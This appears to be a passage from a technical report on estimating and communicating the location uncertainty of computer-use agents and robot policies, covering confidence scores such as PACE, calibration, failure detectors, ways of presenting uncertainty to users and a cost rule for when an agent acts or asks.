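The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the models tended to rate their wrong clicks slightly higher than their correct ones. When the models criticized their answers before rating them, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.55. A third method is to ask the model whether the click is correct and use the probability it assigns to "yes". This worked fairly well for two of the models (0.76 and 0.74) but not for EvoCUA-8B (0.44).

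Training might improve a model's estimates of how likely it is to be wrong. HyperClick trains a model to state its confidence, with an added reward for doing so. This method requires the developer to retrain the model, and Li and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

Sampling avoids retraining but takes about ten times as much computing, because the model answers the same question ten times with some randomness. Widely scattered clicks suggest high uncertainty. SafeGround, a method of this kind, scored between 0.67 and 0.81. Agreement between samples can be misleading, because a model that always mistakes one icon for another will place all ten clicks on the wrong icon.

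### Reading the digits of a click

A language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, so its confidence can be measured without running it again. The obvious measure is the average probability of the tokens in the response. For MAI-UI-8B, that average was 95.2% on ScreenSpot-v2, where 94.5% of its clicks were correct, and 93.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where only 49.4% were correct. Many of the tokens are formatting or reasoning, and their high probabilities can keep the average high even when the model is uncertain about the few digits that determine where the click lands.

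It therefore makes sense to look only at the digits. The Peak Sharpness Score measures the gap between the model's two leading candidates for each coordinate token. Entropy takes all the candidates into account:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

H is 0 when one digit has all the probability and ln 10, about 2.30, when all ten digits are equally likely.

The digits don't matter equally, though. The three models give positions on a scale of about 1,000 steps, so on a screen 3,840 pixels wide, a change of one in the hundreds digit moves the click by 384 pixels and a change of one in the units digit by about four. Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE) weights each digit's entropy by the distance that a change of one in that digit would move the click:

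uncertainty = (100 × H of hundreds + 10 × H of tens + 1 × H of units) ÷ 111

Dividing by 111, the sum of the weights, makes the result a weighted average. The full method includes both coordinates and reverses the sign, so that a higher score means more confidence. Li and colleagues call the weighting a heuristic, because entropy isn't a distance. A model that splits its probability evenly between the digits 4 and 5 has the same entropy as one that splits it evenly between 1 and 9.

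The published example has two clicks by EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata. It gives the entropies of the hundreds and units digits, and the tens-digit entropies below follow from the plain averages.

| | Correct click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Entropy of tens digit | about 1.75 | about 0.43 |
| Entropy of units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Plain average | 1.41 | 0.92 |
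| Weighted by place | 0.35 | 1.90 |

The weighted average is (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 2.29) ÷ 111 = 0.35 for the correct click and (100 × 2.06 + 10 × 0.43 + 0.27) ÷ 111 = 1.90 for the wrong one. It correctly ranks the wrong click as less certain, whereas the plain average ranks them the other way around. When asked whether each click was correct, the model gave "yes" a probability of 98% both times.

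| Method (AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro) | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Probability of "yes, correct" | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Entropy of the whole response | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Peak Sharpness Score | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Entropy of the digits, equal weights | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| PACE | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

PACE did best on all three models and needs only the run that produces the click. On average, using only the digits instead of the whole response raised AUROC by 0.034, and weighting the digits by place added another 0.022. For EvoCUA-8B, the gain from weighting was small enough to be chance. Weights fitted to the data (0.71, 0.28 and 0.01) did equally well, so the exact values matter little.

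### Misses that PACE overlooks

PACE is better at catching large errors than small ones. When Li and colleagues compared correct clicks with misses of at least 150 pixels, its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95. For misses under 50 pixels, it fell to between 0.71 and 0.79, and weighting all digits equally worked better for two of the three models. A near miss usually has the right hundreds digit, so the useful uncertainty is in the tens and units digits, but PACE gives those less than a tenth of the weight. This is a serious weakness for safety because a wrong click on a neighbouring button is often a near miss.

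Round numbers can cause the opposite problem. If a model's probability is split between 499 and 501, the location is known to within two steps, but the hundreds digit is split between 4 and 5. PACE would report considerable uncertainty for a click that may be very accurate.

The method also needs each digit to be a separate token and the coordinates to be on a fixed scale. It can't work with CogAgent-9B, which merges several digits into one token, and it slightly lowered AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose coordinates depend on the size of the image. On a phone screen 2,100 pixels tall, the thousands digit hardly varies, so the weights have to start at the hundreds. Users of a commercial model may not have access to its token probabilities. The models in the main comparison are also much less accurate than today's best, and the remaining errors of a model like GPT-6 Astra may not show up in its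 digit probabilities.

Some errors can't be detected from the probabilities of the coordinate digits. If a model assigns high probability to the wrong icon's location, the entropy is low. If the target is missing, the probabilities are still spread over places on the screen, because no digit means "nowhere". And if the screen changes after the screenshot, a score computed from the screenshot can't reflect the change.

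### Confidence in a robot's next movement

OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, covering the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it is open. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the probability of each chosen token and average them:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) ÷ 7

If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 1.00, the confidence is their average, 0.86. Whether this means an 86% chance that the robot will complete the task is a hypothesis to test, because the policy is trained only to predict the next token. The confidence also covers more than location, and it falls when the policy splits probability between two neighbouring bins, even if they are less than a millimetre apart.

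The experiments covered four policies that write tokens (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA), each on four groups of LIBERO tasks, for 16 combinations. Two versions of OpenVLA with less precise internal numbers, each tested on three groups, brought the total to 22. Each combination had 500 simulated runs, from 50 starting layouts for each of ten tasks. Most of the tests used the confidence before the first movement, when stopping the robot is still safe.

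To measure calibration, they sorted the 500 runs by confidence and split them into 12 groups of about 42. For each group, they took the gap between average confidence and success rate. For example, a group with 90% confidence and 75% success has a gap of 15 percentage points. The calibration error is the average gap.

| LIBERO tasks | OpenVLA: success | OpenVLA: calibration error | UniVLA: success | UniVLA: calibration error |
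|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88.0% | 6.0 points | 96.2% | 8.2 points |
| Spatial | 82.8% | 8.8 points | 97.2% | 16.2 points |
| Goal | 75.8% | 15.1 points | 95.8% | 11.6 points |
| Long | 53.2% | 38.1 points | 93.2% | 13.4 points |

OpenVLA's confidence was least reliable on the tasks it failed most often. MolmoAct showed a similar pattern, but UniVLA and NORA didn't. UniVLA's confidence was too low. It succeeded in 97.2% of the Spatial runs, and since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can explain only a small part of the 16.2-point error. Zollo and Zemel suggest that UniVLA may be underconfident because its tokens stand for compressed patterns of movement, so their probabilities are less directly related to task success.

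A developer who has some runs with known outcomes can correct the confidence afterwards. Platt scaling does this by fitting two numbers, a and b, in the curve

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × confidence + b))

Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error could be twice as large for one of the seven quantities as for another, so they fitted a separate curve for each. In some cases this lowered the error by almost 20%. The curves change the reported confidence but not the robot's movements.

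### Averaging over rephrased instructions

The wording of an instruction also affects confidence. Zollo and Zemel had GPT-4o-mini write 20 versions of each instruction, computed the policy's confidence with each, and averaged the results. The robot still followed the original instruction.

For OpenVLA, this cut calibration error from 8.8 to 5.3 points on the Spatial tasks and from 6.0 to 3.6 on the Object tasks, about 40% in both cases. On the Goal tasks, the reduction was 24%. The error fell by only 7% for NORA and 3% for UniVLA, and it rose slightly for MolmoAct. Zollo and Zemel attribute the improvement to averaging out random variation caused by the choice of words.

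Part of the benefit of averaging confidence over rephrased instructions may come from their unfamiliar wording. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, point out that OpenVLA's LIBERO versions were each trained on only ten instructions, always worded the same way. When they gave the robot a rephrased instruction, success on the Spatial tasks fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. If unfamiliar wording also lowers confidence, averaging would help any policy that starts out overconfident, as OpenVLA does, whether or not the average is more informative about the particular run.

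Their results also show that the policy's confidence barely reflected a change of wording that nearly halved its success rate. The policy was more confident with the training instruction than with any of three rephrasings in 37% of its decisions, compared with 25% by chance.

### Well calibrated but uninformative

A score can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which runs to stop. The Brier score shows why. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split it into two parts:

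Brier score = average of (c − s)² + average of s(1 − s)

Here c is the stated confidence and s is the actual success rate among runs with that confidence. The first part is the calibration error. The second part is small only if the confidence score separates runs that mostly succeed from runs that mostly fail.

Suppose a forecaster ignores the cameras and gives every Spatial run by OpenVLA an 82.8% chance of success, the policy's actual success rate. The forecaster's calibration is perfect, so the first part of the score is zero, and the second is 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142. OpenVLA's own confidence before the first movement scored slightly worse, at 0.150, or 0.145 with rephrased instructions, although the forecaster has the advantage of knowing the success rate in advance. On the Object tasks, the rephrased version beat the constant forecast by only 0.001.

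Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found a similar result when they tested ranking directly. On the long LIBERO tasks, simple summaries of OpenVLA's token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance level.

Ranking can also improve while calibration gets worse. When Zollo and Zemel averaged a run's confidence values up to the current moment, the average separated failures from successes better than the latest value alone. But by the end of the task, the average was still high for the least confident group, even though almost every run in that group had failed.

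Good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate clicks. UGround-V1-7B had the highest AUROC with PACE, 0.90, but when Li, Wu and Meng kept only the more confident half of its clicks, 53% of those were wrong. The model was right only about a quarter of the time overall, so even a perfect ranking would have left about half of them wrong. A program can use PACE as it is to rank clicks for checking, but to calculate expected harm it needs a calibrated probability, which PACE provides only after a further correction such as Platt scaling.

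### Certain of the next move after the task has failed

Confidence is more useful partway through a task. Zollo and Zemel tracked it over time in six of the OpenVLA combinations and repeated the analysis with UniVLA. Calibration improved until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. By the middle of a run, the policy has processed more images, and the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was usually widest there. However, the researchers calculated each run's midpoint after it had ended, so a robot can't just wait for the halfway point.

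Near the end, the gap closed again because the policy's probabilities are for the next movement, not the result. Suppose a robot has knocked over a wine bottle it was supposed to put on a rack. The next movement can still be obvious, such as lifting the arm or reaching for the bottle again, so the policy may give it a probability of 95% even when the chance of success is close to zero.

A policy can also be uncertain when either action would be harmless. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of an empty gripper. If human demonstrators opened and closed it at random on the way to an object, the policy will be unsure whether to open or close it.

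In one of Zollo and Zemel's simulated runs with a wine bottle, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through and stayed low, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. An alarm at 40% would have come before the gripper touched it. In another run, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. In a third, it dipped during a successful grasp, so an alarm would have stopped a good run. These are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how often such an alarm would be right.

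One remedy is to train a separate small network to forecast the result from the token probabilities so far. The usual method teaches it the final outcome at every step. Temporal-difference calibration, the method that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues propose, teaches it to match its own forecast at the next step, and uses the real outcome only at the end:

loss = sum of (forecast now − forecast at next step)² + (last forecast − outcome)²

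If the forecast tends to fall to 0.3 after a fumbled grasp and rise to 0.9 after a good one, training moves the forecast before the grasp towards an average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs.

On long LIBERO tasks that the forecaster had not seen in training, average token probability had a Brier score of 0.364 and an AUROC of 0.48, while the new method reached 0.197 and 0.73. Most of that gain came from training on outcomes, since the usual way of doing so reached 0.206 and 0.72. The choice of training method mattered more on data from a real WidowX arm, where the new method lowered the Brier score from 0.344 to 0.192.

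### Detectors that read the policy's internal state

Flow-matching policies such as π0 have no token probabilities, but any policy has a hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network from which it produces a movement. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called SAFE, which uses a small network to turn the hidden state into a failure score at every step. Its developers train it on recordings of successful and failed runs, without changing the policy.

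The score can rise and fall during a normal run, so a fixed threshold would give false alarms at some moments and miss failures at others. SAFE's threshold varies with time:

threshold at time t = average score at t in successful runs + margin

Conformal prediction sets the margin. A developer who accepts false alarms in 10% of successful runs makes the margin wide enough that about 90% of the held-out successful runs stay below the threshold throughout. As Park, Li and colleagues (2026) make clear in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

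The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the held-out ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE on a real Franka arm after changing the lighting, objects, clutter and instructions. Their own version, SAFECAST, adds runs with such changes to the data used to train the detector and set the threshold. They report F1 averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught.

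| Policy on the real arm | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies, but with π0 neither detector matched the F1 score of an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm scores well on F1 when most runs fail, but it is impractical because it would stop the robot on every run. Still, the comparison suggests that these detectors missed many failures under changed conditions. The team had only tens of real runs for each part of the training and calibration.

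Another weakness of SAFE is that its training counts a failed run as failure from the first step, even if the robot behaved normally until it dropped the object near the end. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through recorded runs frame by frame and marked when each one first went wrong. To reduce the labelling needed, they first train their detector on patterns in the policy's movements, such as freezing, swinging wildly or changing plans between chunks. They then train it on frame-by-frame labels for only the 15% of training runs about which it is least certain.

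With π0 on unfamiliar tasks, FailureSpot distinguished failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the better version of SAFE. With OpenVLA it reached 0.67, slightly below SAFE's 0.68. Detection from movement patterns alone was worse than chance for π0, at 0.31 to 0.42, probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and those movements look steady and purposeful.

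Without using frame-by-frame labels, Park and colleagues train their detector to score the most suspicious moment of a failed run higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, its accuracy averaged 91% on unfamiliar tasks with cubes and 97% on unfamiliar kitchen tasks, with equal weight given to failures caught and successes not flagged. The better version of SAFE reached 80% and 88%. Park's detector takes about a millisecond per step. A vision-language model that judged the camera images took 2.3 seconds, in which time an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel more than half a metre.

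### What the clock gives away

Many published scores for failure detectors may be too high, because the length of a run can reveal its outcome. A simulated run usually ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one continues until time runs out. If successes take about 140 steps and every failure takes 220, a detector that only counts steps can separate them perfectly once the runs are over. The count is much less useful during a run, when someone could still intervene.

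In the *RESCUE* (2026) data, all 262 failures lasted exactly 220 steps, and a count of action chunks separated failures from successes perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The AUROC of another score, based on the time since the robot last made progress, fell from 0.979 to 0.637 after a correction for episode length.

The objection applies to some studies more than others. If the quickest success at a task took 140 steps, researchers can score every run of that task on its first 140 steps only. SAFE's main measure does this, according to *EgoOddball* (2026). Francis-Meretzki and colleagues do it too, and their best detector for each combination of policy and test set had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.86 on unfamiliar tasks, so the detectors respond to more than elapsed time. The objection applies more strongly to tests that count an alarm at any point in a run, as Park and colleagues' do. *EgoOddball* adds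 that even when run length could explain a high score, this doesn't prove that the detector relied on it.

Even when runs are of equal length, a detector can score well by recognizing which tasks are hard and ranking their runs as risky, without using any information about the particular attempt. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) guards against this by comparing each failed run only with successful runs of the same task.

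### From a likely miss to likely harm

Even a perfect failure detector would still miss some harm, because these detectors are trained on whether the robot completed its task. In the SafeVLA-Bench tests, 22% of successful runs broke a safety limit. If a robot knocks over a glass on its way to putting a mug in the right place, the run counts as a success, so the detector learns to give it a low failure score.

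A single confidence score for a click doesn't show where the click would land if it missed. Suppose the Save button is at 512 on the horizontal scale, and the model gives the hundreds digit a 97% chance of being 5 and a 3% chance of being 6. PACE gives the same score whether the control at 612 is Print or Delete All. Calculating expected harm requires a separate probability for each place the click might land.

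Unlike PACE, sampled clicks show where the misses might land. But if there is a 1% chance of hitting Delete All, ten samples will all avoid it 90% of the time (0.99^10). A program could instead calculate the chance by following the less likely digits and multiplying their probabilities, but this takes extra runs of the model. Those probabilities would also need calibrating, which is slow for rare events. By the 3/n rule used earlier for feeding robots, a model that never hit a dangerous control in all 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro items could still do so in about 0.2% of clicks. If each such click did 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm would be about 2 units per click, twice the figure for Delete All in the report's first example.

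## How to state uncertainty about a location

An agent that has a 30% chance of missing its target needs to report that risk in a form that someone can use. According to *SafeGround* (2026), most models that choose where to click output a single point with no measure of confidence, although the correct answer is a region of the screen. An agent could add several kinds of information to that point, each suited to a different error.

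| Form | Example | Error it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence number | 70% | In principle any, but not which | Where else the action might land |
| Region on the image | A circle of 15 pixels around Save | Offset error | Look-alikes elsewhere, and depth |
| Range in millimetres for each direction | 13 mm sideways, 5 mm in depth | Offset error in a physical reach | Whether it is the right object |
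| Short list of candidates | Two mugs, 60% and 40% | Wrong-target error | Anything missing from the list |
| "Not found" | No Save button on this screen | Missing-target error | Whether the target exists somewhere else |

To reveal a stale-view error, any of these also needs the time of the image.

A list of candidate objects should include "none of these" as an option with its own probability. Suppose an agent looking for a mug gives one object a 10% chance of being the mug, another 5%, and "none of these" 85%. Without the last option, the other two probabilities must add up to 100%, so they become 67% and 33%, and the agent seems fairly confident in the first object even though the mug is probably not on the list.

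A region on the image can also be misleading. Some models answer with a box instead of a point, as *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) describes. The box marks the edges of the control the model has chosen but doesn't show how uncertain the choice is, and a model can draw a neat box around the wrong button.

### Circles that cover a quarter of the screen

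*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to draw circles around the clicks of four open models, aiming for 90% of them to contain the centre of the correct control. This took a radius of 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2, depending on the model, and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. Even the smallest ScreenSpot-Pro circle would cover about a quarter of a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screen.

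The circles are large because these models missed between 42% and 73% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets. To contain the target nine times in ten, a circle has to reach from the wrong control to the right one. Varying the radius with the uncertainty of each click helped, but for one model it reduced the radius only from 1,124 to 900 pixels.

A more accurate model would have smaller circles, but only up to some confidence level. GPT-6 Astra hits 92.7% of these targets, so a 90% circle would probably be about the size of a typical target. A 99% circle would again have to be large enough to reach the controls that Astra confuses with each other.

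The circles can also contain the target slightly less often than guaranteed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro, circles designed to contain the target 95% of the time did so 92.6% of the time. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the test clicks differed from those used to set the radius.

The uncertainty score that was best at detecting misses was also best at ranking them by size in only 2 of 16 combinations of open model and dataset. A developer who wants to catch clicks that land far from the target may therefore need a different score from one who wants to catch every miss.

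### Two identical buttons

Suppose an account page has two identical Remove buttons, one beside a payment card and the other beside a delivery address. The user tells the agent to click Remove, and the agent gives each button a probability of 0.5. If the buttons are 300 and 500 pixels from the top of the screen, their average position is

0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 500 = 400

The average position of the two Remove buttons is halfway between them. If the page has a Close Account button there, a click on the average position closes the account. A circle large enough to contain both Remove buttons would also contain the Close Account button.

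When an agent can't tell which of two "Remove" buttons is the right one, it can list both candidates and ask, "Do you want to remove the card or the address?" The user can answer in one word. The list has to describe the buttons by what differs between them, because their labels are the same. If the agent only reports a confidence of 50%, the user learns that something is wrong but not what to do about it. Asking "Are you sure you want to click Remove?" doesn't help either, because the user is already sure of that.

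A model may not divide its probability evenly among candidates when it should. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model picks it from a set of 24. They had GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 assign a probability to every piece. Replacing clearly different pieces with look-alikes raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the stated uncertainty. A model often moved most of its probability to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones.

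The models also rarely asked for clarification, doing so on 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of turns when the pieces were shown as images. A computer-use agent should therefore not rely on its model to detect a tie. On a web page, an ordinary program can search the page's code for other controls with the same label and add them to the list.

### What planning software needs

A robot's motion planner, the program that works out a path for the arm, needs the uncertainty about a location as a region or probability distribution in the robot's own coordinates, not as a circle on a photograph. It also needs the time the camera took the image.

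The earlier example of a reach shows why the direction of the error matters. Its pixel and angle errors combine to 12.8 mm sideways, while the depth error is 5.3 mm, but these directions are relative to the camera. If the camera looks across the table at 45 degrees to the robot's axes, the typical error along each of the robot's two horizontal axes is

√((12.8² + 5.3²) ÷ 2) = 9.8 mm

If the planner receives only "9.8 mm on each axis", it will treat the error as equally large in every direction. The real region is an ellipse, with a typical error of 12.8 mm along one diagonal and 5.3 mm along the other. If someone's hand lies in the direction of the larger error, the planner will underestimate the error towards it by almost a quarter. To avoid this, the perception software can send a covariance matrix, a small table that records the spread along each axis and how the errors on different axes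 are related.

The time stamp lets the planner enlarge the region as the image gets older, in case the target has moved. Without a time stamp, the planner would treat an image from half a second ago as new.

If there are two possible mugs, the planner needs a separate region and probability for each. Merging the two into one distribution repeats the mistake with the Remove buttons and may send the gripper to the empty space between the mugs.

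### What a person needs

Most people can't use a covariance matrix, and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that even percentages can be hard to interpret and act on. A person needs to know what the candidates are, what happens if the choice is wrong, and how to answer. For the account page, the agent could say, "There are two Remove buttons. Removing the card will also cancel your subscription. Card, address or neither?"

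Showing people where a robot's gripper is going can be enough for them to correct a location error. *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) tested people handing objects to a robot, with an error added to the robot's target position in some trials. When an augmented-reality display showed the planned grasp, without any estimate of uncertainty, people moved the object to match it and then held still. Without the display, they kept adjusting as the arm approached and found the task more mentally demanding.

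### How people respond to hedges and scores

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept each move. Only 36% of the moves were correct. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
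| Message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and a hedge when the model's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The hedge worked well when the researchers used the correct answers to place it only on wrong moves, but a real agent doesn't have those answers. When the model's own uncertainty triggered the hedge, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were correct, and acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, this version did no better than the description alone, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

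The result on descriptions is the most useful one for agents that act on a location, because an agent can describe its target without estimating its uncertainty. An agent that announces "I'm about to remove the card ending in 42" gives the user a chance to catch a wrong target even when the agent is confident. Participants judged recordings, though, and might behave differently while working with an agent.

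More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

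Some displays changed people's behaviour in unwanted ways. Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. When each step had a score, people clicked the answer's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when there were no scores. They also searched the web less. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The model's confidence was often too high, so better calibrated scores might have helped more.

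Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, ran a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published in advance) and also found no benefit from showing uncertainty alone. When they added guidance on what people and the AI system are each good at, participants were better at relying on their own judgement when it was right, and performance improved somewhat.

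Robots can express uncertainty through movement. Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 36 people pack pill boxes with a robot arm that showed how confident it was that a box was defective, either with icons on a screen or by hesitating. These signals affected how people made decisions and how transparent they found the robot. But *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that most such signals convey only whether the robot is uncertain, or how much. A hesitating arm doesn't show whether the robot is unsure which cup to take or where the cup's handle is.

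Admitting uncertainty may also increase trust. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) is a field study of a robot that asked passers-by for help. In interviews, ten people said they trusted the robot more as a result, and six reported no significant effect. Greater trust is not necessarily good, since people may then check the robot less.

### Highlighted regions

Studies of medical images show how people respond when software marks a location. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), 12 specialists looked at X-rays with heatmaps showing which areas most influenced a model's diagnosis. On abnormal X-rays, they disagreed with the heatmap's location 45.8% of the time, although they agreed with the model's yes-or-no diagnosis on 26 of 30 examinations. They trusted the system more when they agreed with it, and almost none would have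 changed their own decision. The study was small and had no control group.

A heatmap of this kind shows what influenced the model, not where the target probably is. A computer-use agent that displays one should label it clearly, or users may mistake a bright spot for a confident estimate of the target's location.

Accurate highlighting can help. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that marks on the image helped doctors who were not radiologists, but the experiment used only correct advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested explanations of varying quality and found that they harmed performance when their correctness didn't match that of the AI's advice, such as when a correct diagnosis came with an inaccurate explanation. A precise outline around the wrong button could similarly make a mistake more convincing.

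### Questions for people who can't see the screen

Neither an outline on a screen nor a question about "the upper button" helps a blind user. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded four blind or low-vision people using a web agent for a week. In 75 of 576 feasible requests, several options fitted the instruction and the agent picked one without asking. Interviews about a sample of ambiguous requests showed that participants had not known about the alternatives in 95% of cases.

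Their own agent, Morae, pauses at such points and presents the options as labelled choices that a screen reader can read aloud. It plays one sound when it needs an answer and another when an action succeeds. Peng and colleagues also recommend asking users to accept or undo the result, so they have a chance to catch an error they couldn't see.

Ten blind or low-vision people completed an average of 5.5 of nine tasks with Morae and 3.9 with OpenAI's Operator. Morae took 129 seconds per task, compared with 87 for Operator. In a separate test, only about 60% of Morae's pauses came at the right point, and it missed about 30% of the pauses it should have made. Participants asked for a confidence cue, vibration signals and control over how often the agent paused.

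When an agent tells someone where a physical object is, it can state its uncertainty in terms the listener can check by touch. "The mug is in front of your right hand, but I can't tell which side the handle is on" is more useful than "70% confident".

### Answers that take one press

People with motor impairments may need to answer with a single switch. One established method reads the options aloud in turn, and the user presses the switch at the right one. With two seconds per option and probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, reading the likeliest first gives an average wait of

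2 × (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1) = 3.2 seconds

The reverse order takes 4.8 seconds. The agent also has to treat silence as no answer, because the user may be unable to press the switch in time.

*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) tested a button that let people correct a service robot while it worked. With the button, they interacted with the robot more often but felt less anxious. Younger participants had trouble predicting the robot's next action, so they didn't know when to press, which suggests that the robot should announce each movement before making it. *REALM* (2025) compared help requests designed to need little input with giving the user full control of the arm. It recruited its ten participants through campus mailing lists, and the button study didn't focus on motor impairment, so neither study shows how well these methods work for people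 who have no other way to answer.

### Warnings that people stop reading

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Because most clicks are correct, even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent misses 2% of its clicks, and the detector flags 80% of the misses and 10% of the correct clicks. In 1,000 clicks, the detector gives 16 justified warnings and 98 false ones. The user learns that dismissing the warning is right about six times in seven.

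If the detector flagged only 1% of correct clicks, about 10 of its roughly 26 warnings would be false, so most would be justified. But people may then take the absence of a warning as reassurance. In the puzzle study, participants accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model had failed to hedge, compared with 56% of wrong moves when there were no hedges, though a difference that small could be chance.

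The form of the reply matters too. In the hospital trial described earlier, typing a patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than clicking to confirm them. Typing may be too much effort for someone who uses a switch, but choosing between "card" and "address" also takes more thought than pressing OK. Reading the most likely option first saves time, but users can get into the habit of choosing whatever comes first. Varying the order may be safer before an action that can't be undone, even if the answer takes a second or two longer.

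## When to act, look again, ask or stop

Once an agent has an estimate of its chance of error, it can act, look again, ask someone or stop. Each option has drawbacks, and the best choice depends on how they compare.

### The price of a question

Suppose a click has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong click does h units of harm. Acting at once then costs p × h on average. If a question costs the user c units of time and attention and removes the error, the agent should act without asking only when

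p × h < c, or p < c ÷ h

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as having to ask, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure should ask, because its 1% chance of error is ten times that limit. If a wrong click is no worse than having to ask, asking is never worthwhile.

Some errors may also remain after the user answers a question. If the chance of error after the answer is q, the question is worth asking only when (p − q) × h is more than c. The wording of the question matters partly because a user who presses OK without reading it leaves q equal to p, so the question takes time without preventing any errors.

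Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, trace the old idea of declining to answer when errors are too serious to Chow, who worked out the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities are known. They measure a system's usefulness by adding up the value of the actions it takes and subtracting a fixed penalty for each abstention. A system that always abstains therefore gets the lowest possible score, even though it makes no errors.

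The limit for acting depends on which alternative takes the least effort, and that may be a second look rather than a question. Suppose a second look takes a tenth as much effort as a question and corrects half of the errors.

| Choice | Average cost, if a question costs 1 |
|---|---|
| Act at once | p × h |
| Look again, then act | 0.1 + 0.5 × p × h |
| Ask | 1 |

Acting at once has the lowest expected loss when p × h is below 0.2, looking again when it is between 0.2 and 1.8, and asking when it is higher. Raising h from 200 to 1,000 lowers the limit on p for acting at once from 0.1% to 0.02%. The agent should then look again when p is between 0.02% and 0.18%, and ask when it is higher.

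These limits apply to calibrated probabilities, not to raw scores such as PACE.

### When a second look is worth more than a question

Looking again doesn't interrupt anyone, but it helps only if it gives the agent new evidence. *LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to check their own clicks. The model proposes a location, and a program marks it on the screenshot with a red dot inside a ring. The program then shows the model a detailed 512-by-512-pixel patch around the dot. The model can propose another location, confirm the current one, or report that it cannot carry out the instruction on this screen.

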